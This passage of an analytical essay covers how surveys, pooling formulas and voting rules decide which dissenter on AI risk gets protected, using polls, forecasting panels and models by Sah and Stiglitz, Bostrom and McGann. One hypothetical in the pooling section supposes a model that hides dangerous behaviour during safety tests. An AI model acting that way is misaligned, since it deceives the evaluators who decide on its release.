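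The survey's own results support part of the criticism. Respondents asked about extinction or disempowerment from AI advances in general gave a median answer of 5%. Others, asked about the same outcome caused specifically by a human inability to control AI, gave a median of 10%. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause that outcome, so the second scenario can't be more likely than the first, and the wording seems to have doubled the estimate.

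Katja Grace, who leads the series, responded to questions about its methods in *FAQ* (2025). The survey's design reduces self-selection. The invitations gave few clues about the content, and the surveyors assigned many questions at random, so someone interested in extinction couldn't seek out the questions about it. The design doesn't remove the effect of question wording, but the team has made fairly modest claims about the numbers. In a statement quoted by Gizmodo, they wrote that expert predictions "should not be seen as a reliable guide to objective truth", though they are one useful piece of evidence.

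O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, analyzed 4,260 responses from people who had posted AI papers online. The team, at University College London, objected that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk and treats researchers as if they could foresee the future. It asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and did not ask for any probabilities. Of the 3,718 people who answered the question, 3.4% wrote about existential risk. Malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs.

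The paper came out in March 2026, but the researchers answered the survey in June and July 2024. That was before reasoning models arrived, as Tech Brew (2025) points out, and two years before the Hugging Face attack. The 3.4% is therefore a poor guide to what researchers think now.

The 3.4% figure for existential risk also doesn't contradict the AI Impacts figures. Someone who puts a 10% chance on extinction could still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening, and many more people might rank existential risk second. The UCL team also put "alignment and control" (4.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) in separate categories. Adding them to existential risk gives 8.4%, or somewhat less if some answers fell into more than one category. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* explains that the team tried automated methods but ended up sorting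 the answers by hand, so the team itself chose to split them into three categories.

The UCL survey is less one-sided on the pace of development. About four in ten researchers disagreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible, while 29% agreed, according to Tech Brew. Rejecting top speed is a much weaker position than wanting a slowdown. The 51% who thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable were more likely than others to want the fastest possible development, but also more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% versus 1%). A tool that sorted researchers by how powerful they expect AI to become would group some of the most worried researchers with some of those most eager for fast development.

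Many researchers don't belong to either camp. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey by Bao and colleagues, who classed 41% of 2,352 AI scientists as seeing both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21% of the public. In another survey they cite, 77% of 475 AAAI members preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit to pursuing general intelligence directly. Almost anyone could agree with that, whatever balance they consider acceptable.

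Opinion among AI researchers may have shifted since 2023, when only about a third preferred slower progress. Sandle (2026) reported in November, in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favored slowing or stopping frontier development. But this is a news report of a single headline figure, which combines people who would slow down with people who would stop. The 2023 question was also about "global AI progress", which is broader than "frontier development", so some researchers could have given the cautious answer in November and the opposite one in 2023 without changing their minds.

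A small majority among respondents may not be a majority in the field either. The UCL team emailed 99,516 people and reported a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the questionnaire. The 4,260 responses they analyzed amount to 4.3% of those invited. Suppose 55% of respondents want a slowdown. If supporters were twice as likely as everyone else to reply, they would make up only 38% of the field. If they were half as likely to reply, they would make up 71%. A published margin of error doesn't cover this uncertainty, and a larger sample wouldn't reduce it if the two groups' response rates stayed the same.

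*Pacing the Frontier* has 1,171 signatures from employees of the leading companies, but the signatories are not a representative sample. In the UCL results, researchers in firms were more likely than those elsewhere to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks, which is a small clue about the views of employees who didn't sign.

### Forecasters and specialists

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and members of the public. In the round that began in April 2026, it asked when AI would complete software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, with an 80% success rate. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives median answers of 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. The public expected the slowest progress,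 yet most Americans tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast, so many of them must have reasons for caution other than a belief that superhuman AI is close.

In a Forecasting Research Institute survey that closed shortly before June 12, the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the US, Britain or the EU would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds by 2030. A forecaster can expect such a restriction while opposing it. The survey report, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, also describes a disagreement about how much of the world's catastrophic risk involves AI. Some panelists thought AI would play a part in almost any future catastrophe, while others treated the main non-AI dangers as separate. Two people who are equally afraid of AI could therefore give very different percentages, and a tool that stored only the percentages would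 make them look like opponents.

A forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), criticizes an earlier round in which the panel considered slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030. The post argues that even the slow scenario was extremely aggressive. If so, a panelist who expected much less progress had no suitable answer and would appear in the results as expecting at least "slow" progress. The survey also asked what share of panelists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, and the Institute reported the answers as the probability of the scenario itself. These can differ a lot, since someone who is 90% sure that progress will be moderate might still expect a third of the panel to call it something else.

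Most people who work on AI safety are worried about AI risk. In February 2026, the organizers of a gathering of AI safety leaders asked attendees to estimate the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. A researcher who said 5%, the median answer among conference authors in 2023, would have been one of the less worried people there. The organizers chose the guests, though, so these figures mostly reflect whom they invited.

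An audience can be just as strongly self-selected. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on 89 people who attended a discussion at Harvard of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of existential risk from unimpeded AI development was already 50% when they arrived and rose to 70% by the time they left. A deliberation tool used in that room to find the neglected minority would have found the skeptics.

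National security professionals were more evenly divided. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), 61% put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate to keep pursuing global AI leadership. The survey question is close to asking whether the probability has reached the action threshold, so it is more useful than one that asks only for an estimate. The Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 pause letter, supported the survey. MIT Sloan describes a similar result from a Delphi study, in which experts answer in rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. The 272 experts rated catastrophic AI risks far above the levels that safety standards usually tolerate. Seeing the group's answer tends to draw people toward it, so the experts' final judgments may look more uniform than their initial ones.

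### The American public

*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) collects five national polls from 2026. The table leaves out people who gave no opinion.

| Poll | Sample | Question, in brief | Too fast, slow or stop | About right or current pace | Too slow or speed up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, January 23–26 | 1,005 registered voters | Is the use of AI moving too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 59% | 33% | 6% |
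| CBS News/YouGov, September 16–18 | 2,051 adults | What should US companies do about the speed of AI research and development? | 55% (slow 43%, stop 12%) | 37% | 7% |
| Quinnipiac, September 24–27 | 1,202 adults | Should companies stop or slow powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated, keep the current pace or move faster? | 77% (slow 47%, stop 30%) | 14% | 5% |
| AP-NORC, September 24–28 | 2,140 adults | Is AI technology in the US developing too fast, not fast enough or about right? | 64% | 27% | 8% |
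| Economist/YouGov, October 2–5 | 1,381 registered voters | Is AI advancing too quickly or too slowly? | 71% | 21% | 1% |

Hardly anyone wants AI to go faster, but the anti-caution side also includes people who are happy with the current pace. Together, the two groups range from 19% in the Quinnipiac poll to 44% in the CBS poll.

Those two polls took place about a week apart, and both let people choose between slowing and stopping. The 22-point gap in their totals is far larger than their margins of error can explain. Quinnipiac's question added the words "until their safety can be evaluated", which make stopping sound temporary and imply that nobody has evaluated the systems yet. Support for stopping was 30% in Quinnipiac's poll and 12% in the CBS poll, which didn't include those words. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* summarizes its own poll as showing that Americans want to slow AI development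 but not stop it, which is fair given the question CBS asked. Someone who saw only Quinnipiac's results would conclude that nearly a third of the country wants a halt.

Republicans are more likely to say AI is moving too fast than to want companies to slow or stop. Between 54% and 59% said "too fast" or "too quickly" in the three polls that asked them, but only 41% chose slowing or stopping in the CBS poll. If the gap comes from the questions rather than the polls' timing or samples, a Republican who wants companies to slow or stop is in the party's minority, even though most of the party agrees that AI is moving too fast. Fear of losing to China could explain the gap, since people can worry about the pace of AI and still want the US to stay ahead.

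AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) probably gives the best single estimate, 64%. Its panel is probability-based, meaning the pollsters recruit people by random selection instead of letting them sign up. Fox's 59% in January and the Economist's 71% in October are a poor measure of change over the year, because Fox asked about the *use* of AI and the Economist asked about its advance.

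Supplying a scenario changes the count further. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes an October 2025 Yahoo News/YouGov survey of 1,770 adults, 53% of whom said it was "somewhat" or "very" likely that AI would destroy humanity. The pollsters asked people to rate the likelihood of extinction, while the UCL survey's 3.4% counts only those who named it, unprompted, as their single greatest worry. The two figures therefore don't show that the public is fifteen times more worried than researchers. "Somewhat likely" also has no fixed meaning, and one respondent may have been thinking of 5% and another of 60%.

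The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) finds that a majority of voters support binding oversight of AI under several different framings. The institute favors strong regulation and wrote the questions itself. Even so, support for oversight appears to depend less on wording than support for a halt, which more than doubled when a poll added a few words about safety.

The public is more pessimistic than the experts on most comparisons. In a 2023 British government survey used by O'Donovan and colleagues, 28% of the public thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 9% of the researchers in their own sample. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) summarizes a Pew Research Center study of more than 5,000 American adults and 1,000 AI experts, in which the experts expected much more good from AI in medicine, education and the economy, but both groups wanted more regulation.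 An expert who is optimistic about AI and favors regulating it agrees with most experts on both questions, and would be on the cautious side of many votes.

### The same view in different rooms

The table shows which side a tool that protects the minority would help in each group. It leaves out the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which predicted what governments would do rather than saying what they should do.

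| Reference group | Measure | Result | Minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI conference authors, 2023 | Preferred pace | 35% slower, 27% current, 38% faster | Cautious, on a vote to slow down |
| AI researchers, 2024 | Develop AI as quickly as possible? | About 40% against, 29% for | Supporters of top speed, though opponents have no majority |
| AI researchers, November 2026 | Slow or stop frontier development? | More than half in favor | Anti-caution, on thin evidence |
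| Company staff, 2026 | Signatures only | 1,171 for tools to control the pace | Unknown |
| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | Chance of extinction or disempowerment by 2100 | Median 25% | People with low estimates |
| National security professionals, 2026 | Is the risk at or above the tolerable level? | 61% yes | Anti-caution |
| US public, 2026 | Pace of AI | 55–77% too fast, slow or stop | Anti-caution |

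People who want AI to continue at its current pace would be in the minority and need protection in a public consultation today, but they would have won a vote among conference authors in 2023. Whoever invites the participants therefore has a good deal of control over which side the tool protects, even without changing the rules. An organizer who wanted to give opponents of a slowdown extra speaking time could open the discussion to the whole public. The same tool would do more for the cautious side in a group of researchers like those of 2023.

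The wording of the question can also change which side is protected, even when the participants come from the same population. CBS and Quinnipiac both polled American adults in the same month. Suppose each answer formed a cluster and Zaghouani's rule protected clusters below the median size. With the CBS answers, the rule would protect people on both sides, the 12% who want to stop and the 7% who want to speed up. With Quinnipiac's answers, it would protect only people who oppose slowing down, the 14% who want to keep the current pace and the 5% who want to go faster. The 30% who want to stop would be too numerous to qualify.

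## What formal models predict about pooling, vetoes and defaults

After an organizer has chosen the participants and worded the question, someone has to turn the answers into a decision. A formula can combine participants' probabilities into one number, or a voting rule can set how many votes are enough. Mathematical models of these steps make it easy to switch the dissenter's side while keeping everything else the same, which hardly ever happens in a real group.

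### Three ways to combine ten opinions

Suppose each member of the ten-person panel estimates the probability that the new model will cause serious harm if the company releases it. The panel could pool the estimates with any of three common formulas:

- The arithmetic mean is the sum of the ten probabilities divided by ten.
- The median is the middle estimate. With ten people, it lies halfway between the fifth and the sixth when the estimates run from lowest to highest.
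- The geometric mean of odds uses the odds of harm, which are the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm. An estimate of 50% gives odds of 1, and 1% gives odds of 1/99. The formula multiplies the ten odds together, takes the tenth root and converts the result back into a probability.

| Panel | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine say 1%, a cautious dissenter says 50% | 5.9% | 1.6% | 1% |
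| Nine say 50%, an anti-caution dissenter says 1% | 45.1% | 38.7% | 50% |
| Nine say 99%, one says 50% | 94.1% | 98.4% | 99% |

The last panel repeats the first with "harm" and "no harm" swapped. Each formula gives 100% minus its result for the first panel, so all three are neutral.

Some very similar formulas give different results depending on whether people estimate the chance that something will happen or the chance that it won't. In an example from *Aggregating forecasts*, Alice puts the chance of rain at 80% and Bob puts it at 99%. The geometric mean of their odds corresponds to a 95.2% chance of rain. The geometric mean of their probabilities is 89.0% for rain but 4.5% for no rain, which would imply a 95.5% chance of rain. If the first panel used this formula, it would find a 1.5% risk when the members estimated the chance of harm and a 7.5% risk when they estimated the chance of safety,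 so the wording of the question could unintentionally determine the decision.

Even a neutral formula can give one dissenter more influence than another. Each of the two dissenters in the table moves the arithmetic mean by 4.9 percentage points, one up from 1% and the other down from 50%. Each also changes the geometric mean of odds by a factor of about 1.6, which adds only 0.6 points to an estimate of 1% but takes 11.3 points off an estimate of 50%. Neither dissenter changes the median.

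The choice of pooling formula matters a lot when estimates are close to zero, as many estimates of catastrophic risk are. If nine members say 1%, a tenth who says 100% raises the arithmetic mean to 10.9%, while one who says 0% lowers it only to 0.9%. So the arithmetic mean gives a lone alarmed member far more influence than a lone skeptic whenever the others think the risk is low. The geometric mean of odds gives the skeptic much more influence than the arithmetic mean does. If nine members say 10% and one says one in a million, the arithmetic mean is 9%, but the geometric mean of odds is about 3.4%.

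If one panel member says exactly 0%, the geometric mean of odds is zero, however high the other estimates are. Jensen Huang's 0% for the end of the world in 2030 would do this to any panel he joined. Likewise, one estimate of 100% brings the group's estimate to 100%, and if a panel includes both, the formula is undefined. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) treats this "veto effect" as an advantage, because it lets every member rule out an outcome they detest. That makes sense when a group is choosing an outcome, but in a forecast, a member who gives a catastrophe no chance removes it from the group's estimate without preventing it.

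An organizer could set a minimum estimate, but the choice of minimum would determine how much the skeptic lowers the pooled estimate. If nine members say 10% and the organizer raises the tenth's estimate from 0% to 0.1%, the pooled estimate is 6.5%. Raising it to only one in a million gives 3.4%.

### Which formula suits which disagreement

Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, argue that the right formula for pooling estimates depends on what the estimates mean and how their sources are related. Averaging is correct when the estimates describe alternative cases and only one case applies. In their example, "Cambridge" could mean the English city or the one in Massachusetts. If a claim has a 30% chance of being true of one and an 80% chance of being true of the other, and both readings are equally likely, its probability is 55%.

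The panel would be in the same position if its members disagreed about how the model works. For example, the dissenter might think the model can hide dangerous behavior during tests, while the other nine think the tests are reliable. If the dissenter has a one-in-ten chance of being right, the correct estimate is the arithmetic mean, 5.9%.

*Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the arithmetic mean as a rough default for anyone who doesn't know which expert to trust. A commenter objected with a lottery example. Nine people say a ticket has a one-in-100-million chance of winning and the tenth says one in ten, so the average is about one in 100 and the ticket looks like a bargain. The reply used another example, the chance of catching a virus that contains a particular genetic sequence. Nine people estimate one in 100 million from the sequence's length, but the tenth has looked the sequence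 up and found it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19.

The ten numbers are the same in both stories, so a formula that uses only the numbers can't distinguish a fool from the one person who checked. A tool that also stored the tenth person's reason would let a reader do so.

Neither kind of average is right if the members have separate evidence. The same post describes two experts who both start at 50%, independently find evidence against a claim and end up at 25%. Their combined evidence lowers the probability to 10%. But if both started at 10% and independently found evidence that raised their estimates to 25%, the combined probability is 50%. A panel that records only final estimates can't tell whether two estimates of 25% should make it more worried or less.

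In *Geometric Pooling*, Pettigrew and Weisberg consider two people who have watched different tosses of the same coin, one seeing 70 heads in 100 tosses and the other 30 in 100. Each assigns probabilities to the coin's possible biases, and geometric pooling combines these into a distribution with a single peak at 50% heads. The peak is in the right place, although the method treats the evidence as half as strong as it is. Arithmetic pooling leaves two peaks, near 30% and 70%, which Pettigrew and Weisberg count as poor performance because the 200 tosses together support a value near 50%.

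If a panel is divided between two theories of how a model works, a distribution with two peaks describes its members' views better than one centered between them, because none of them holds the middle view. Arithmetic pooling of the members' full distributions therefore preserves this kind of dissent, but reducing the result to one number loses it.

Another of their examples shows when one person's zero should rule out an outcome for the group. One person sees the first toss land heads, and another sees the second land tails. Each gives zero probability to the sequences they know didn't happen, and geometric pooling correctly gives heads then tails a probability of one. Arithmetic pooling still gives a one-third chance to two heads, which the second person has already ruled out. Pettigrew and Weisberg add that the two could more easily tell each other what they saw. A panelist who has checked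 that a model can't reach the internet may have good grounds for a near-zero estimate of one danger, but nobody can have observed that the world won't end in 2030.

Forecasting records offer some help in choosing a formula. Tammet and colleagues cite studies of forecasting tournaments in which averaging the logarithms of the odds, then pushing the result further from 50%, improved scores. A commenter on *Average probabilities, not log odds* reports that on Metaculus, a forecasting site, the median and the average of log odds consistently beat the average of probabilities on single yes-or-no questions. But researchers can score only settled questions, and nobody can check a panel's forecasts of human extinction against past cases. A formula that does well on elections could still do badly with a lone warning about something unprecedented.

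Surveys often report medians. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 1% chance that an AI-related catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of the world's population by 2030 if AI progress is rapid, and a 0.08% chance if it is slow. Both medians would be the same whether the most worried tenth of experts had said 5% or 90%. Using the median limits the influence of cranks and people who exaggerate, but it also hides how alarmed the dissenters are. For a precaution with an action threshold of 30%, the mean estimate among the AI safety leaders surveyed in February (34%) would have been high enough to trigger action, but the median (25%) would not.

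### When a probability is high enough to act

Suppose a precaution costs C, whether or not the harm would have happened, and prevents a loss of L if it would have. If the probability of harm is p, the expected loss without the precaution is p × L. The precaution is worth taking if p × L is greater than C, so the action threshold for p is C/L.

Tammet and colleagues apply this standard model to an AI system's answers. If an answer has a 30% chance of being faulty, sending it for human review is worthwhile when review costs 20% of the loss from a faulty answer, but not when it costs 40%.

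Suppose delaying the release costs $5 million and would prevent a $100 million loss, so the threshold is 5%. If the delay costs $47 million instead, the threshold is 47%. The table shows whether each dissenter changes the decision the panel would have made if all ten members had agreed with the majority.

| Formula | Cautious dissenter, 5% threshold | Anti-caution dissenter, 5% threshold | Cautious dissenter, 47% threshold | Anti-caution dissenter, 47% threshold |
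|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Geometric mean of odds | No | No | No | Yes |
| Median | No | No | No | No |

A dissenter changes the decision when the threshold lies between the majority's estimate and the pooled one. With the arithmetic mean, only the cautious dissenter changes it at a threshold of 5%, and only the anti-caution dissenter changes it at 47%. With the geometric mean of odds, the cautious dissenter changes it only at thresholds between 1% and 1.6%, while the anti-caution dissenter changes it at any threshold between 38.7% and 50%. A company that chose this formula because it did well in forecasting tournaments would make it harder for this cautious dissenter to change the decision, probably without knowing it.

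The difference between formulas is easy to overlook if the threshold is 50%. Tammet and colleagues prove that for two estimates, the arithmetic mean and the geometric mean of odds always fall on the same side of 50%, so checking only whether each formula favors "yes" or "no" can't distinguish them. In a larger group, the two means can fall on opposite sides. If nine people estimate 40% and one estimates 99%, the arithmetic mean is 45.9% and the geometric mean of odds is 52.4%. Decisions about catastrophes usually have a much lower threshold because the possible loss is so large.

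A panel that pools only p will miss some objections. Someone who thinks the danger is overstated gives a lower p, but someone who doubts the remedy disputes L, and someone who thinks delay is too expensive disputes C. If the $5 million delay would prevent only half of the $100 million loss, the threshold doubles to 10%. The first panel's mean of 5.9% would then be too low to justify the delay, even though nobody has changed their mind about the risk. A tool for the AI debate should therefore ask for separate estimates of at least p, L and C.

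### Harm that cannot be undone

Irreversible harm lowers the threshold by making L larger. The loss is limited if a company can withdraw a faulty model and repair the damage, but if the damage is permanent, L also includes everything that people would otherwise have enjoyed or achieved. A tenfold increase in L reduces a 5% threshold to 0.5%. This argument depends only on the size of the losses and is separate from moral arguments for giving the two sides different burdens of proof.

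Waiting can also be worthwhile because it keeps a choice open. Suppose a company has a model that is worth $100 million if it is safe but would cause a permanent loss of $1 billion if it isn't, and there is a 5% chance that it is unsafe. Releasing it now has an expected value of $45 million. If the company instead waits for a test that will show whether the model is safe, and the delay reduces the model's value by $10 million, the expected value is $85.5 million. The company should wait, even though an immediate release would be profitable on average. But if it could recall an unsafe model after losing only $50 million, releasing it now would be worth $92.5 million, and the company shouldn't wait.

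The argument against caution is that delay can also cause permanent losses. Patients may die while waiting for a treatment, and a country that loses its lead in AI may never recover it. In the example with the permanent loss, if delay costs $60 million instead of $10 million, waiting is worth $38 million and immediate release is better. Irreversibility therefore favors caution only if the losses from acting are harder to undo than the losses from waiting, or much larger.

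For waiting to be worthwhile, the company must also learn something from it. If the test reveals nothing, the delay sets the company back and leaves it with the same choice. Amodei made this kind of objection to a pause in 2023. An anti-caution dissenter who makes this objection could change sides once a good test exists, so it would be useful to record which test they are waiting for.

### One approval, a majority or all five

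Many groups count votes instead of combining probabilities. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) studies how an organization's structure affects which mistakes it makes, and *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) extends the analysis to committees. In a hierarchy, a project needs approval at every level, while in a polyarchy any one unit can approve it. A committee can require any number of approvals in between.

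Suppose five reviewers decide independently whether to release a model. Each approves a safe model 80% of the time and an unsafe one 20% of the time. If q is a reviewer's chance of approving, the probability that all five approve is q⁵, and the probability that at least one does is 1 − (1 − q)⁵. For rules that require two, three or four approvals, the probability of release is the sum of the probabilities of every outcome with at least that many approvals.

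| Approvals needed | Safe models released | Unsafe models released |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 33% | 0.03% |
| Four | 74% | 0.7% |
| Three (a majority) | 94% | 6% |
| Two | 99% | 26% |
| Any one | 99.97% | 67% |

Requiring unanimous approval gives each cautious reviewer a veto and stops almost every unsafe model, but it also stops two out of three safe models. Letting any one reviewer approve a release has the opposite effect and releases two out of three unsafe models.

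Sah and Stiglitz show that the best rule depends on how common bad projects are, how much harm they do and how reviewers err. If one model in ten is unsafe, a majority is the best rule for these five reviewers when an unsafe release does between about 2 and 36 times as much harm as a safe one does good. Requiring four approvals is best between 36 and 576 times, and requiring all five is best between 576 and about 9,200 times. Above that, the company shouldn't release the model even if all five approve, because the expected harm still outweighs the expected good.

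With reviewers of this quality, a lone veto is therefore a reasonable way to handle disasters but a poor one for ordinary product defects. The veto also becomes stricter as the group grows. Ten such reviewers would all approve a safe model only 11% of the time. Sah and Stiglitz find that the best number of approvals to require rises with the size of the committee, but more slowly than the committee grows.

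Their model includes the cost of evaluating projects, and they discuss delay separately. Sequential reviews can take longer than a simultaneous vote, and a project can lose value in the meantime if competitors act first, as in a race for a patent. A dissenter who thinks a group is too cautious may therefore have a good objection to a chain of approvals, even if each step is sensible.

The reviewers in the formal model report only "approve" or "reject", because sharing everything they know would be impractical. A dissent-preserving tool can relax that restriction. If four reviewers approve and the fifth rejects, the vote suggests that the AI model is very probably safe, but the fifth reviewer's explanation may describe a flaw that the others can check in an afternoon.

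### The unilateralist's curse

Often nobody chose the rule that any one person may act. Many people in 19th-century Australia were in a position to introduce wild rabbits, and in 1859 a landowner, Thomas Austin, did. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses the case to illustrate a general problem. If several well-meaning people can each take an action that affects everyone, the one who most overestimates its value will usually decide whether it happens. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) begins with a similar problem in auctions, where the winner may have overpaid because everyone else valued the item at less.

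In their model, each person's estimate of an action's value is the true value plus a random error, and people act if their estimate is positive. The errors are as likely to be too high as too low, with a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is −1, one person would wrongly go ahead 16% of the time. With five people, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 58%. The group is biased toward action even though nobody in it is selfish or reckless, because one person's mistake is enough for the action to happen.

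Bostrom and colleagues note that a veto creates the same problem "with merely the sign reversed". If an action has a true value of +1 and any of five people can block it, someone will wrongly block it 58% of the time. They mention the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. The unilateralist's curse is therefore an equally strong argument against letting a single engineer release a model or stop a good one.

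People don't always use it so evenly. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, which defends acting alone, observes that people bring up the curse especially when they want to stop someone else from doing something potentially harmful. The model justifies this selective use only when a mistaken action is harder to undo than a mistaken veto. Bostrom and colleagues say the curse is milder, but still present, when people can reverse the action.

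Their first remedy is for everyone to share their data and reasoning before anyone acts. A tool that records dissent without giving the dissenter a veto can help both sides do this. They suggest that each person demand stronger evidence before acting alone if disagreement persists or people can't communicate. In one version of the model, the best threshold for acting rises from an estimated value of zero to 0.54 if two people can act and to 1 if four can. Someone with a veto should discount their own pessimism in the same way.

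*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that people who understand the situation and adjust for it largely avoid the curse, so it shouldn't be treated as a flaw in all groups. The mathematics is right, but to adjust, each person must know roughly how many others could act and how error-prone they are. An AI company would have to guess how many rivals had built a similar model and decided against releasing it, because rivals usually keep that secret.

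The curse can also arise between companies, even when each one uses a good rule internally. Suppose five companies develop similar models, and each has five reviewers like those in the table. If every company releases by majority vote, the chance that at least one releases an unsafe model is 26%, compared with 6% for a single company. If every company requires unanimity, the chance falls to 0.16%, and at least one company still releases a safe model 86% of the time. The veto hurts each company much more than it hurts the public, because people can get a similar model elsewhere. The calculation assumes that all 25 reviewers judge independently and that no company drops the veto because its rivals are getting ahead.

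### What a supermajority protects

McGann (2004), in *The Tyranny of the Supermajority*, argues that majority rule protects the worst-off minority better than supermajority rules do, because it makes a bad outcome easiest to overturn. Supermajority rules, which people often defend as a protection for minorities, protect a minority that likes the status quo but make it harder for a minority suffering under the status quo to change it.

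In one illustration of the argument, eight legislators form groups of three, three and two, and a proposal needs five votes. Any two groups can pass a law together, so the smallest has as much bargaining power as the others. Requiring six votes, though meant to help minorities, takes away all of the smallest group's bargaining power, because the two larger groups can still pass a law together but neither has enough votes with the smallest.

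Whether this rule protects the cautious side depends on the status quo. A lone cautious member can block a model's release if the company needs consensus to release it, but a lone anti-caution member can keep the industry unregulated if a legislature needs consensus to pass a regulation. The figures in the table of reviewers apply to both cases. Under unanimity, five legislators who each support a useful regulation 80% of the time and a harmful one 20% of the time would pass only 33% of the useful regulations and 0.03% of the harmful ones.

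The United States largely combines the two arrangements that favor the anti-caution side. Several companies can each release a powerful model, so a release often needs only one willing company. A new federal law normally needs the House, the Senate and the president, so any one of them can often block it. The White House's suspension of two Anthropic models in 2026 was an exception because it used existing export controls rather than a new law.

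A supermajority rule also preserves the text of the law, but not its effects. The AI systems left unregulated in 2015 were much weaker than those left unregulated today. Someone who was content with no rules in 2015 may therefore now be in the minority that needs the law to change, even though no legislator has voted on anything.

McGann's argument is weaker when a group can't reverse its decisions. A minority that loses a vote on taxes can join a new majority and change them next year, but if a company publishes a dangerous model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), a later majority can't recall every copy. Majority rule also helps minorities by letting them trade votes across issues, but a release panel votes on one model at a time, so a lone dissenter has little to trade.

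### Reviewers who share their mistakes

Almost all the figures for votes and vetoes rest on the assumption that people make mistakes independently. If five colleagues rely on the same test and the test misses a danger, all five may miss it.

Suppose that on half of all models the five reviewers share one judgment, which is right 80% of the time, and on the other half they judge independently as before.

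| Approvals needed | Safe models released, independent reviewers | Safe models released, partly shared judgment | Unsafe models released, independent reviewers | Unsafe models released, partly shared judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 33% | 56% | 0.03% | 10% |
| Three | 94% | 87% | 6% | 13% |
| Any one | 99.97% | 90% | 67% | 44% |

Under unanimity, unsafe releases become more than 300 times as common. A veto doesn't help when no reviewer sees a reason to use it, so a company that relies on unanimity for safety should worry a lot about whether its reviewers think alike. Adding one reviewer who runs different tests may help more than adding several who read the same report. Shared errors can also make a group too cautious. If five reviewers share an exaggerated fear, they will all reject a safe model, and letting any one of them approve it won't help.

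The examples also assume that reviewers are equally likely to reject a safe model and approve an unsafe one. Commercial pressure could make them lenient. If each approves 95% of safe models and 50% of unsafe ones, a majority vote releases half of the unsafe models, while requiring unanimity releases 3% of them and 77% of the safe ones. If fear of blame makes reviewers too strict, so that each approves half of the safe models and 5% of the unsafe ones, requiring unanimity releases only 3% of the safe models. Letting any one reviewer approve a model releases 97% of the safe models and 23% of the unsafe ones. A veto for the cautious side is therefore more useful in a company where commercial pressure makes reviewers lenient, and an easy route to approval is more useful where fear of blame makes them strict.

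Real participants may be dishonest or have different goals. If a ten-member panel uses the arithmetic mean, a cautious member who believes the risk is 5% can raise the result by 9.5 points by saying 100%, while a skeptical member who also believes 5% can lower it by only half a point by saying 0%. With the geometric mean of odds, that 0% could bring the result to zero. An organizer who expects exaggeration from the cautious side therefore has a reason to avoid the arithmetic mean, and one who expects it from skeptics has a reason to avoid the geometric mean of odds. The median limits both kinds of exaggeration but ignores an honest lone dissenter.

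The 80% and 20% in these examples are also invented. A company could estimate its reviewers' real error rates for common faults by having them review models with known defects. For a catastrophe that has never happened, it can test them only on dangers someone has already thought of, and a lone dissenter may be worried about a different one.

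## Arguments for and against protecting both sides equally

The formal models show which dissenter a veto or a pooling formula favors, but not whether a group should favor one dissenter over another. Some philosophers think everyone who rejects the common view deserves the same protection. Others would treat dissent more strictly when a mistaken dissenter could do a lot of harm. Part of the disagreement comes from treating recording an objection, believing it and acting on it as a single step, even though an argument for equal treatment at one of these steps may fail at the next.

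### Mill's case for hearing everyone

In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill wrote that if everyone in the world but one person agreed, they would be "no more justified in silencing that one person" than he would be in silencing them. He argued that nobody is infallible, so an opinion that almost everyone rejects may be true. If it is true, silencing it takes away people's chance to correct a mistake. If it is partly true, it may supply something the common view lacks. Even if it is false, people who never have to answer it gradually forget the reasons for what they believe.

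These premises apply whatever the opinion is about, so in the ten-person panel they support protecting the member who sees a danger as much as the member who thinks the danger is imaginary.

Mill's argument against silencing dissent applies less well to a group that is short of time. A panel with one afternoon can't examine every objection properly, and leaving an objection out of a summary doesn't silence its author, who can publish it elsewhere. The argument is therefore a strong reason to let dissenters put their case where others can find it, but a weaker reason to give each of them an equal share of the meeting.

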